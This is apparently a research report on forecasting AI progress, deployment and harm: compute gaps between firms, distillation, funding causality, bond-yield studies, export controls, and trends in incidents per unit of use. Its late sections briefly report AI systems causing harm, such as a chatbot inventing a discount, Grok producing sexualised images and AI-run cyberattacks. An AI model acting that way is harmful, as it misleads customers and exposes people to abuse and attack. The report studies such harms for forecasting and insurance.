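Research skill could give a poorer firm such an advantage. DeepSeek invented a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and a way to reduce the memory that models need while running. A firm short of chips also has good reason to try risky methods that would save a lot of compute, while a leader might avoid them because it would lose much more from a failed run. But richer firms can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concludes that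 research skill probably favours the richer firms on balance.

A well-funded firm can still lose its researchers. Axios reported in August 2026 that many of Google's top AI staff had left, including its chief scientist. Google had the second-largest capacity in the comparison, but its best model at that point was 8 points behind Anthropic's. Google has since released Gemini 4.

Copying is quicker than inventing. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1. But even a firm that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy, especially from firms that publish their methods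 and models. Copying also did not spare Z.ai and MiniMax the cost of their own experiments.

Training on a rival's outputs helps followers the most. In this method, often called distillation, the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Denain and Wu cite its claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. That could amount to 100 billion tokens, while researchers have distilled R1 with only about 4 billion.

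DeepSeek tested this method by training several sizes of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on R1's outputs. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 62.1%, but one with 1.5 billion reached only 33.8%. On the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems, these two Qwen models scored 94.3% and 83.9%, so a small model can look almost as good as its teacher if the test is narrow enough.

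The savings in compute also depend on the test. For the distilled Qwen models, Epoch AI finds a several-fold saving on GPQA and a more than hundredfold saving on MATH. It guesses that the saving is several-fold across broad sets of tests. Followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning, and leaders can refuse to sell access to their best models.

A failed or disappointing training run can hurt any firm, and rich firms have the most expensive ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI could recover because it had other models in development, but a firm that can afford only one large run a year has no such backup. Budgets should therefore predict a rich firm's results over several releases better than its result on any one of them.

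### Whether followers have caught up

Taking these effects together, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that firms with a tenth of the compute probably couldn't compete fully at the frontier, but didn't rule it out. The best evidence against this view came that summer. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world on its index, 3 points behind the leader (*Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). On the ECI, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored higher than any model Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had released by early August. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

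If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute and used it three to five times as efficiently, the remaining two- or threefold gap would be worth 3 to 5 ECI points. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind, so under these assumptions its score is what the argument implies for a follower that makes good use of distillation and copied methods.

The assumption that Chinese firms have a tenth of the compute could also be wrong. They rent chips through cloud companies and obtain others illegally. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy at most about 115,000 H100s. If the real gap is smaller than tenfold, Moonshot's efficiency was less remarkable and the link between compute and capability is stronger than it looks.

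Many of these followers publish open-weight models, so the lag of open-weight models is another measure of the gap. In October 2025, Epoch AI put that lag at three months and about 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, its estimate is four months and 8 points. The gap has stayed about the same or grown slightly. At 14 points a year, though, a gap of 8 points takes almost seven months to close, so four months may be too low.

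Tests outside the general index support the longer estimate. In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for popular benchmarks. These figures compare only released models, and the leaders have stronger ones they have not released.

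Followers may struggle to pay for more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's top six AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Faster AI-assisted research at the leading firms could also widen the gap, even if relative budgets stay the same.

### What a firm's funding can rank

Computing capacity is a good predictor of which few firms can lead. From March 2023 to early August 2026, every model that set a new ECI record came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which were also the three firms with the most capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records since the start of September 2024. Earlier success may have brought these firms some of their capacity, but the pattern is still useful if the aim is only to predict where the next record will come from.

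Budgets are a poor way to rank firms within that group. GPT-4 led for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A threefold difference in capacity corresponds to about 5 ECI points, but the 90% interval around a single score is often 3 to 6 points wide, and a model released three months later typically scores 3 or 4 points higher. A forecaster should therefore treat firms within a factor of three of each other as roughly tied, and use their recent models and release schedules to rank them.

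A firm with a tenth of a rival's budget will probably be behind, but by less than the budget gap alone suggests. Good followers have trailed by 3 to 5 points and weaker ones by 10 or more. In time, the lag has been about three months to a year. For safety planning, this range means that once the best-funded firms have a dangerous capability, much poorer firms may have it within a few months, and some of them will publish the weights.

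## Telling whether money leads progress or follows it

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI released GPT-4, the best model available at the time, seven weeks later, but it had finished training the model in August 2022. A forecaster who knew only the announcement and release dates could wrongly conclude that the money had paid for the model. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine two weeks after announcing the investment, so it must have known how good the model was when it invested.

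Funding and capability can rise together because money buys progress, because progress attracts money, or because something else, such as cheaper chips, drives both.

### What each explanation predicts

If investment causes progress, a firm's models should become more capable only after it has obtained chips and done the research. Money for rented chips might affect released models after six months to a year, and money for a new data centre after two to four years. Firms that received investment should also improve more than firms that did not.

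If progress attracts money, funding should jump soon after a strong release or a rise in revenue, since investors can agree a deal within weeks. *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021) describes how this process can reinforce itself. Early successes attract imitators, whose money raises share prices, and the higher prices look like further success.

New methods are a more plausible common cause of investment and progress than cheaper chips. OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, showed other developers what was possible and gave investors a reason to pay for more chips. Cheaper chips could also drive both, in which case firms with flat budgets should improve too, because the same money buys more computing. But better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute.

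Timing alone can't show whether money causes progress, because investors look ahead. If they expect a good model next year, they may invest now, and the money will come first even if the firm could have built the model without it. The explanations can also all be true at once. Anthropic's better models brought in customers, whose payments now help buy computing for its next models.

### Causal studies of venture capital

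Economists studying venture capital have faced the same problem. They usually address it by looking for money that arrived for reasons unrelated to new inventions.

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, used a change in US pension rules. Before 1979, many pension managers avoided venture funds because the law seemed to forbid such risky investments. The government then clarified that a pension fund could hold some such investments as part of a broader portfolio, and venture fundraising grew quickly. The new rule had nothing to do with which technologies were about to succeed. If patenting then rose most in the industries that relied on venture capital, the money probably helped cause the increase.

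Across 20 industries and three decades, Kortum and Lerner found that more venture capital led to significantly more patents. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of what industry spent on research and development, but it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations, roughly three times as many per dollar as industry's own spending. Part of the effect may come from start-ups patenting more of their inventions to impress investors.

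In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied what kinds of firms the extra money creates. They followed 12,285 US start-ups first funded between 1985 and 2004, and compared those that started in busy quarters for venture capital with those that started in quiet ones.

| Outcome by the end of 2010 | First funding in a busy quarter | First funding in a quiet quarter |
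|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups from busy quarters failed more often, but those that went public were worth more. Multiplying the chance of going public by the average value gives about $38 million per start-up for busy quarters and $26 million for quiet ones. This comparison is crude because share prices varied from year to year, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf still found higher valuations for start-ups from busy quarters when they compared firms that went public in the same year.

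Good ideas might have attracted the money in those busy quarters. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should not depend on what start-ups are inventing. But pension funds and university endowments often set aside a single sum for buyout and venture funds together, so venture funds tend to get more money when buyout funds do. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the variation in venture funding predicted by buyout fundraising, the effects on failure and value both grew. The same investors also made riskier choices in busy quarters, so the pattern was not just due to inexperienced investors joining in.

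Their method assumes that buyout fundraising affects start-ups only through venture capital. This may not be quite true, because cheap credit helps buyout funds and could also help start-ups' customers. Leaving out firms first funded during the dot-com boom, between 1998 and 2000, also reduced the effect on failure by more than half, though it left the effect on value almost unchanged.

Recessions provide evidence of what happens when money becomes scarce. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched venture deals to 2.68 million US patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30%, while late-stage deals hardly changed. In normal times, patents from venture-backed firms were 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the 1% most cited, but in recessions they were only twice as likely.

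A recession could reduce the supply of good ideas as well as the supply of money, so Howell and colleagues separated early-stage start-ups by when they had last raised money. Those that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no decline in patent quality, which suggests that a shortage of money mattered. Firms that patented in both good times and recessions produced equally good patents in both, so the overall decline in quality came from a change in which firms were patenting. Investors seem to have switched to safer start-ups.

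### What carries over to AI firms

These studies make it plausible that money causes some AI progress, and that it mainly affects which young firms exist and how much risk they take. A boom that funds riskier projects should produce more failures, so if several AI start-ups from the current boom fail, that will not show that investors wasted their money. Forecasters should expect outcomes to vary more among firms that started in a boom.

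The effects are probably not the same size for AI firms. The start-ups in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample raised $5.5 million on average in their first round, whereas frontier developers raise tens of billions. Venture capital was also scarce in the period that Kortum and Lerner studied, so many good ideas probably lacked funding. AI firms now receive most of the world's venture capital, so an extra dollar is likely to achieve less. If the chip supply is fixed, that dollar may only raise economic rents.

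Frontier developers may not get through a recession as easily as the late-stage firms in Howell and colleagues' data. Late-stage firms are often close to covering their own costs, but a frontier developer may need to raise far more every year. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at firms that keep their best methods secret, and there are only about ten frontier developers to study, compared with thousands of start-ups.

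### Interest rates as a forecast

Market prices might forecast AI progress more directly than funding does, because investors lose money if their expectations are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer by dramatically speeding up economic growth, or if they doubt humanity will survive it. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

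A simple version of the textbook model is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − effect of uncertainty

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% a year would raise the real interest rate by 18 percentage points. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made this argument in January 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

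Whether AI-driven growth raises or lowers interest rates depends on who benefits from it. Caleb Maresca built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect their wages to suffer. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence against rapid AI progress.

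The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines interest rates around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

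To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. A test with weaker assumptions about release dates gave 8%. With 30 days on each side, the figures were 13% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

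They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 of the 30 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and bond yields fell clearly around those releases. For the other 13, the forecast moved later and yields did not clearly change. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI progress.

It is much harder to tell what investors had concluded. In the simple model, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi count both extinction and the end of scarcity as extreme outcomes. If the whole effect were on growth, the 30 releases together would have lowered expected growth by almost 1.5 points a year. It seems strange that good news about AI would make investors so much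 more pessimistic about the economy.

Maresca's model offers one alternative, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss others. AI could enrich people who save most of their gains, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Or it could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Howard Kung and colleagues suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which is another puzzle.

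Bond yields can suggest that investors take AI's economic effects seriously, but they can't be used to forecast capability. Someone predicting ECI scores two years ahead should give them almost no weight.

### The market reaction to DeepSeek

Share prices are more closely connected to AI firms, but they depend on profits, which can fall when capability rises. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear overall change in Nvidia's share price or in the S&P 500 index of large US companies around the 30 releases. But Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025 in reaction to DeepSeek, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

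The fall in share prices came a week after DeepSeek released R1, and a month after it published the low cost of the final training run for its previous model, so investors could have reacted sooner. They seem to have become more attentive when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart, just before the fall. A forecaster who assumes that prices reflect technical news immediately would have dated this news too late.

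Nvidia's profits depend on how many chips it sells and at what price. Investors who believed that R1's methods would let developers train good models with fewer chips would expect more capability per dollar and lower profits for Nvidia, so the fall in its shares could reflect optimism about capability. Investors might also have worried that cheap Chinese models would take customers from American developers, leaving them with less money for chips. Other companies' share prices do not show which belief drove the fall. Cheaper models should have helped big buyers of chips, but Meta's shares rose by about 2% that day while Alphabet's fell by about 4%.

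Investors who expected demand for chips to collapse were wrong, since the hyperscalers' capital expenditure kept growing rapidly.

The fall also complicates the bond study. Google and OpenAI released models on 30 and 31 January, so the period around those releases includes the market's reaction to DeepSeek. To check whether a few dates drove their result, Andrews and Farboodi removed up to three at a time. Yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when some combinations of dates were removed.

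### Export controls as a natural experiment

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly for military reasons. The controls look like a natural experiment because they reduced some developers' access to chips for reasons unrelated to their individual research skill. An analyst could compare Chinese and American progress before and after the controls. If Chinese developers slowed from 12 ECI points a year to 10 while American developers stayed at 14, the estimated effect would be a loss of 2 points a year.

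The comparison has serious problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls began, and the investment boom that followed affected the two countries differently. Few comparable language models existed before October 2022, so it is also hard to know how China would have progressed without the controls.

Chinese firms could still get advanced chips under the US export controls. Nvidia sold them slightly weaker versions of its restricted chips until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. The firms could also use chips they had already bought, rent capacity abroad or buy smuggled hardware. An analyst who doesn't know how much computing power the firms lost can't work out how much capability each lost chip would have provided.

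American developers are also a flawed comparison group. Chinese developers learned from American models and trained on their outputs, which reduced the damage from having fewer chips. Chips that Nvidia could not sell in China may have gone to American buyers and helped them advance. The controls encouraged Chinese firms to find more efficient methods and develop their own chips. The US government adjusted the rules as Chinese AI improved, so capability and policy affected each other.

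Some later changes to the rules were too brief to offer cleaner tests. In April 2025 the US stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and about three months later it said it would grant licences. The effect of such a short interruption would be almost impossible to detect in released models.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure the effect of access to chips, not of funding, because a Chinese firm with plenty of money might still be unable to buy the chips it wanted. A forecaster can conclude at most that these leaky controls did not stop good Chinese developers from staying within about a year of the frontier. Those developers might have been closer without the controls.

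### Tests for a forecaster

A forecaster can begin by measuring how much each firm's distance from the frontier changed over a year. Using the distance instead of the score removes improvements that all firms share, such as those from cheaper chips. The forecaster then compares this change with lagged funding, which is the money the firm received one to two years earlier, and with the money it received in the following six months. If the later funding matches the change better, progress is probably attracting money. Eight firms over three years would give only 24 observations, so the result could easily be due to luck. Investors who correctly anticipate progress would also make the earlier funding look more important than it was.

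Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by studying AI spending funded by money raised for unrelated reasons. Meta, for example, pays for AI mostly with advertising profits. Suppose those profits unexpectedly rise by $10 billion, Meta spends $4 billion of it on AI computing, and its next models score 1 ECI point higher as a result. The estimated effect is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25 points per $1 billion of computing. This estimate is valid only if advertising profits affect Meta's models only through spending on AI computing, and AI progress does not affect the profits. Meta now uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, so profits from before about 2023 would be safer to use than recent ones.

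Meta's results before and after a spending increase also offer a useful comparison. The company greatly increased its spending after the disappointing Llama 4, so the increase was not a response to success. Its 2026 models were closer to the frontier. This improvement is what one would expect if money buys progress, but firms often do better after an unusually bad result anyway. SpaceXAI spent heavily over roughly the same period but fell further behind, so money can't be the whole explanation.

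A forecaster can set the test in advance for Anthropic's IPO in November 2026. If Anthropic extends its lead in early 2027, the IPO money will not be the reason, because it will have had too little time to affect released models. A larger lead in 2028 would be better evidence that the money led to progress, but still not strong evidence, because Anthropic already had large cash reserves and could have paid for a good deal of computing without the IPO. A funding round is most informative when the firm would otherwise have had to cut its research.

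## Estimating deployment and the harm that comes with it

Even if money produces better models, a forecaster still has to estimate how much people will use them and how often that use will cause harm. The data on both are poor, because providers publish usage figures only when they choose to and most incidents are never publicly recorded.

### How funding becomes use

As long as chips are the main limit on AI use, spending on them should increase use soon after they start running. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

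Counting H100-equivalents understates how fast the capacity to run models grows, because running a model depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

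Funding can also pay for free or cheap use. If a free user costs a provider $1 a month to serve, $1.2 billion from investors would cover 100 million free users for a year. Selling below cost works the same way, except that customers pay part of the bill. If the funding stops, this use will shrink unless the provider finds another source of income, such as advertising.

Anthropic doesn't seem to depend on such subsidies. Customers paid it almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and serving them cost at most about $2.7 billion if it took no larger a share of Anthropic's computing bill than in the first half of the year. Some heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions may still cost more to serve than they pay.

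Sales staff turn funding into business use more slowly, because a large company may test a model for months before relying on it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. These worries are often reasonable. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Trout and colleagues also have anecdotal evidence that a company's use jumps when it moves from a trial to everyday operation, so a sales campaign may increase use only a little at first and then by a lot.

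### Measures of deployment

The common measures of deployment scale have grown at very different rates. The figures for messages and business spending come from Trout and colleagues.

| Measure | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than half the population in some countries, early 2026 | Counts occasional and constant users equally |
| Messages | ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold from 2024 to 2025 | One message can start hours of work by an agent |
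| Tokens | Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year | Reasoning models use far more tokens per task |
| Business spending | Spending on access to leading models grew 25-fold from 2023 to 2025 | Prices change quickly |
| Revenue | Anthropic's grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Leaves out free use |

User counts are becoming less informative. Where more than half the population already uses AI, the number of users can't double, but each person's use can still grow many times. The counts are also hard to compare across products, because Epoch AI has weekly figures for some and monthly figures for others. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a month appears in every monthly count but in at most about half of the weekly ones.

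Token counts come closer to measuring how much work models do, but they rise when models reason for longer, even if people don't ask for more. Google's count also includes the AI-written answers that appear with ordinary searches.

Spending can understate or overstate growth in AI use. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A business with a constant AI budget may therefore get far more work done each year. But many businesses switch to better and more expensive models when they come out, so their spending can grow faster than their use.

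The most recent evidence of growth is Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to almost $17 billion a year later. It grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, from about $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion, and by 47% in the third. The shortage of chips may explain some of this slowdown. Even growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year (1.47⁴). October's run rate was about a fifth above the third-quarter average.

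People did not necessarily use Anthropic's models 12 times as much. Its revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, while the share of its computing bill spent on serving paying customers fell. If the total bill grew fourfold and the shares were close to their upper limits of 44% a year earlier and 27% in the first half of 2026, the cost of serving those customers grew only about 2.5-fold (4 × 27 ÷ 44). Each dollar of that cost would then have brought in nearly six times as much revenue as a year earlier. More efficient inference probably explains part of this increase, and higher prices may explain the rest. Some of the new revenue presumably came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, so Anthropic's growth overstates the industry's.

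Sales figures don't include AI firms' use of their own AI. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

The right measure of deployment also depends on the type of harm. Harm from emotional dependence on a chatbot probably grows with the number of people who use it and the time they spend on it. Harm from deleted files is more likely to grow with the number of tasks that agents carry out, much as road crashes increase with miles driven.

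### The incident-to-usage study

Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile for AI. No public source records both incidents and use, so they combined several sources into an index of incidents and an index of use. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year, and averaged the series in each index.

| Index | Series | Adjustments and gaps |
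|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative and frontier AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Needs a news report or a volunteer's submission |
| Incidents | OpenAI's moderation actions, notices received in the EU and reports to a US child-protection centre | EU data begin in 2024 |
| Incidents | Anthropic's account bans and reports to the same centre | No bans data for 2023, when reports were zero; part of 2024 estimated |
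| Incidents | 173 lawsuits over generative or frontier AI | Mostly American |
| Use | Monthly users of Google's Gemini | Leaves out most business use |
| Use | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Leaves out most business use |
| Use | Daily messages to ChatGPT | Begins in 2024 |
| Use | Tokens served by all providers | Rises with longer reasoning |
| Use | Business spending on access to models | Counted twice, to balance the consumer figures |

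The researchers averaged OpenAI's three sources into one series and Anthropic's two into another to avoid giving either company too much weight. They also left out a bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024, which made up more than 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative moderation actions that year. The removal followed a change in company policy and had little to do with how often the model caused harm. For the lawsuits, they started with 415 entries in a university database, merged four pairs of duplicates and searched for terms related to generative AI. This left 217 cases, of which 173 dated from 2023 to 2025.

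By 2025, the usage index had reached 19.26 and the incident index 3.77. The change in incidents per use is therefore

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

Recorded incidents per unit of use were roughly 80% lower than in 2023. Trout and colleagues round the average yearly growth to 4.5× for use and 2× for incidents, which means incidents per unit of use fell by about 56% a year (2 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.44).

Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 incidents in a billion uses. A year later it causes 2,000 incidents in 4.5 billion uses, or 444 per billion. After two years it causes 4,000 incidents in about 20 billion uses, or 198 per billion. Each use is much safer, but society has four times as many incidents to deal with. With use growing this fast, incidents per use would have to fall by 78% a year to keep the total from rising.

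### How far to trust the fall

Three annual values give only two yearly changes, which is too few to establish a trend. To check whether any one source drove the result, the researchers removed each series in turn. The 2025 ratio ranged from 11% of its 2023 level (without ChatGPT's weekly users) to 31% (without the AI Incident Database). When they removed two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception left out the lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, so the incident index contained only the companies' incomplete figures.

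The published ranges don't quite fit the method that Trout and colleagues describe. Removing one of the five usage series from a simple average could raise the average by about a quarter at most, but removing ChatGPT's users raised the usage index by 74%, to 33.58. Series that begin in 2024 may have entered the calculation in some other way. The 80% figure is less reliable than the direction of the result, which still seems sound because each public source of incidents grew far more slowly than use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled.

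Under-reporting could explain part of the fall. For the true rate to have stayed constant, the share of incidents recorded would have had to drop about fivefold in two years, for example from 10% to 2%. A drop that large seems unlikely, so under-reporting doesn't seem to explain the whole fall. But the share probably did drop, because journalists lose interest in routine failures and victims may not realise that AI was involved. In a study by Epoch AI, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

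Media attention has the opposite effect. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer scrutiny by journalists. The database collects news stories, so it grows when more reporters cover AI, although it merges stories about the same event into one entry. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs this effect.

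The number of violations a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. If OpenAI doubles its moderation staff, it will find more violations even if users behave as before. Many of these violations caused no harm because the company stopped them. Greater effort to detect misuse makes the incident index rise faster, so the true fall in incidents per use could be larger than 80%.

The only comparison within one company shows a smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by just 12.5%. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. But the indices may also exaggerate the improvement, because they divide incidents mostly from consumer products by a measure that includes fast-growing business spending and longer model reasoning.

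These two rates of improvement give a forecaster a plausible range. If use grows 4.6× a year, as fast as capacity for running agents, recorded incidents would double each year with a 56% yearly fall in incidents per use, and quadruple with a 12.5% fall.

### Other counts and surveys

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on AI, shows a similar trend. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites its totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Recorded incidents therefore grew about 56% a year, or 2.4-fold in two years. Dividing this growth by the growth in the usage index implies that incidents per use fell by 87%. But this is only weak confirmation, because the AI Index takes its incident counts from the AI Incident Database, which is also one of Trout and colleagues' sources. Williams and Scurrell also cite the security company CrowdStrike,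 which observed an 89% yearly rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries.

A total incident count can hide opposite trends in different types of harm. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type of harm. Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination incidents fell in 2025, while those involving people's interactions with AI, such as delusions linked to chatbots, rose. Incidents of malicious use grew eightfold from 2022, or about 2× a year. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, the developer was unknown, because a scam victim can rarely tell which model the scammer used. The database is therefore little use for linking a particular firm's funding to the harm its models do.

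More detection can even make a count rise while people are becoming safer. According to Epoch AI (2026), major organisations published about 1,550 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit such flaws. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were using their models to help defenders find flaws before attackers did, and each published vulnerability was one that someone could now fix.

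Surveys avoid some of these problems because people report incidents directly, including those no journalist covered. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Epoch AI found no detectable increase in the share of adults affected since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is useful evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people.

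The polls could easily have missed a smaller increase. Suppose each poll reached 2,000 people and 10% reported an incident. The difference between the two polls would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a true rise from 10% to 11% would probably go unnoticed. Polls of individuals are also weak evidence about attacks on companies or governments, and three months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

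Far more people report harm in surveys than there are recorded incidents. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 17% of US adults said that someone had scammed them out of money, which would be around 45 million people. Few victims report these crimes, according to *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026). Nobody knows how many of the scams involved AI, but even if only one in a thousand did, there would be 45,000 victims, compared with 362 incidents of every kind in the AI Index for 2025.

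### Rare and severe harm

Incident counts give a wrong refund policy and a death the same weight. A single entry can also cover many harmful acts. Booth cites an estimate that SpaceXAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in January 2026. At that rate it would produce about 160,000 in a day, and a database that merges reports of the same event could count them as one incident.

The worst harms can dominate the total cost. Suppose 1,000 incidents cost $10,000 each one year, for a total of $10 million. The next year, use grows 4.5-fold and incidents per use fall by 56%, so 2,000 incidents cost $20 million. Suppose a new capability also brings a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private insurance above that level. The expected loss is then $20 million plus 1% of $50 billion, or $520 million, which is 52 times the previous year's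 loss. But there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen that year and the recorded loss is only $20 million.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest losses per incident are rising. In their example from 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a discount that a tribunal later made the airline honour. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying that false statements in AI-written search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026 families had filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI developers. These are selected examples, and some are still only allegations. But it makes sense that errors become more expensive as people trust AI with more important tasks.

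New capabilities can make severe harm possible even if the model makes fewer mistakes. For example, a model that is better at finding software flaws is also more dangerous when a criminal uses it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fit categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. But the catalogue had no category for what set the most dangerous attackers apart, such as letting AI run an entire attack without human help, so counting techniques would have missed the most important change.

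Sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI notes. This is some evidence that the danger is not extreme. But if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% each month, there would still be a 94% chance of six months without one (0.99⁶), so six such months can't rule out a risk of that size.

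Severe harm may also affect many users at once. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A serious flaw in one of those models could reach thousands of companies on the same day. A faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024, unrelated to AI, cost the US tens of billions of dollars. An insurer can't treat such losses as independent, even if each customer usually has few incidents.

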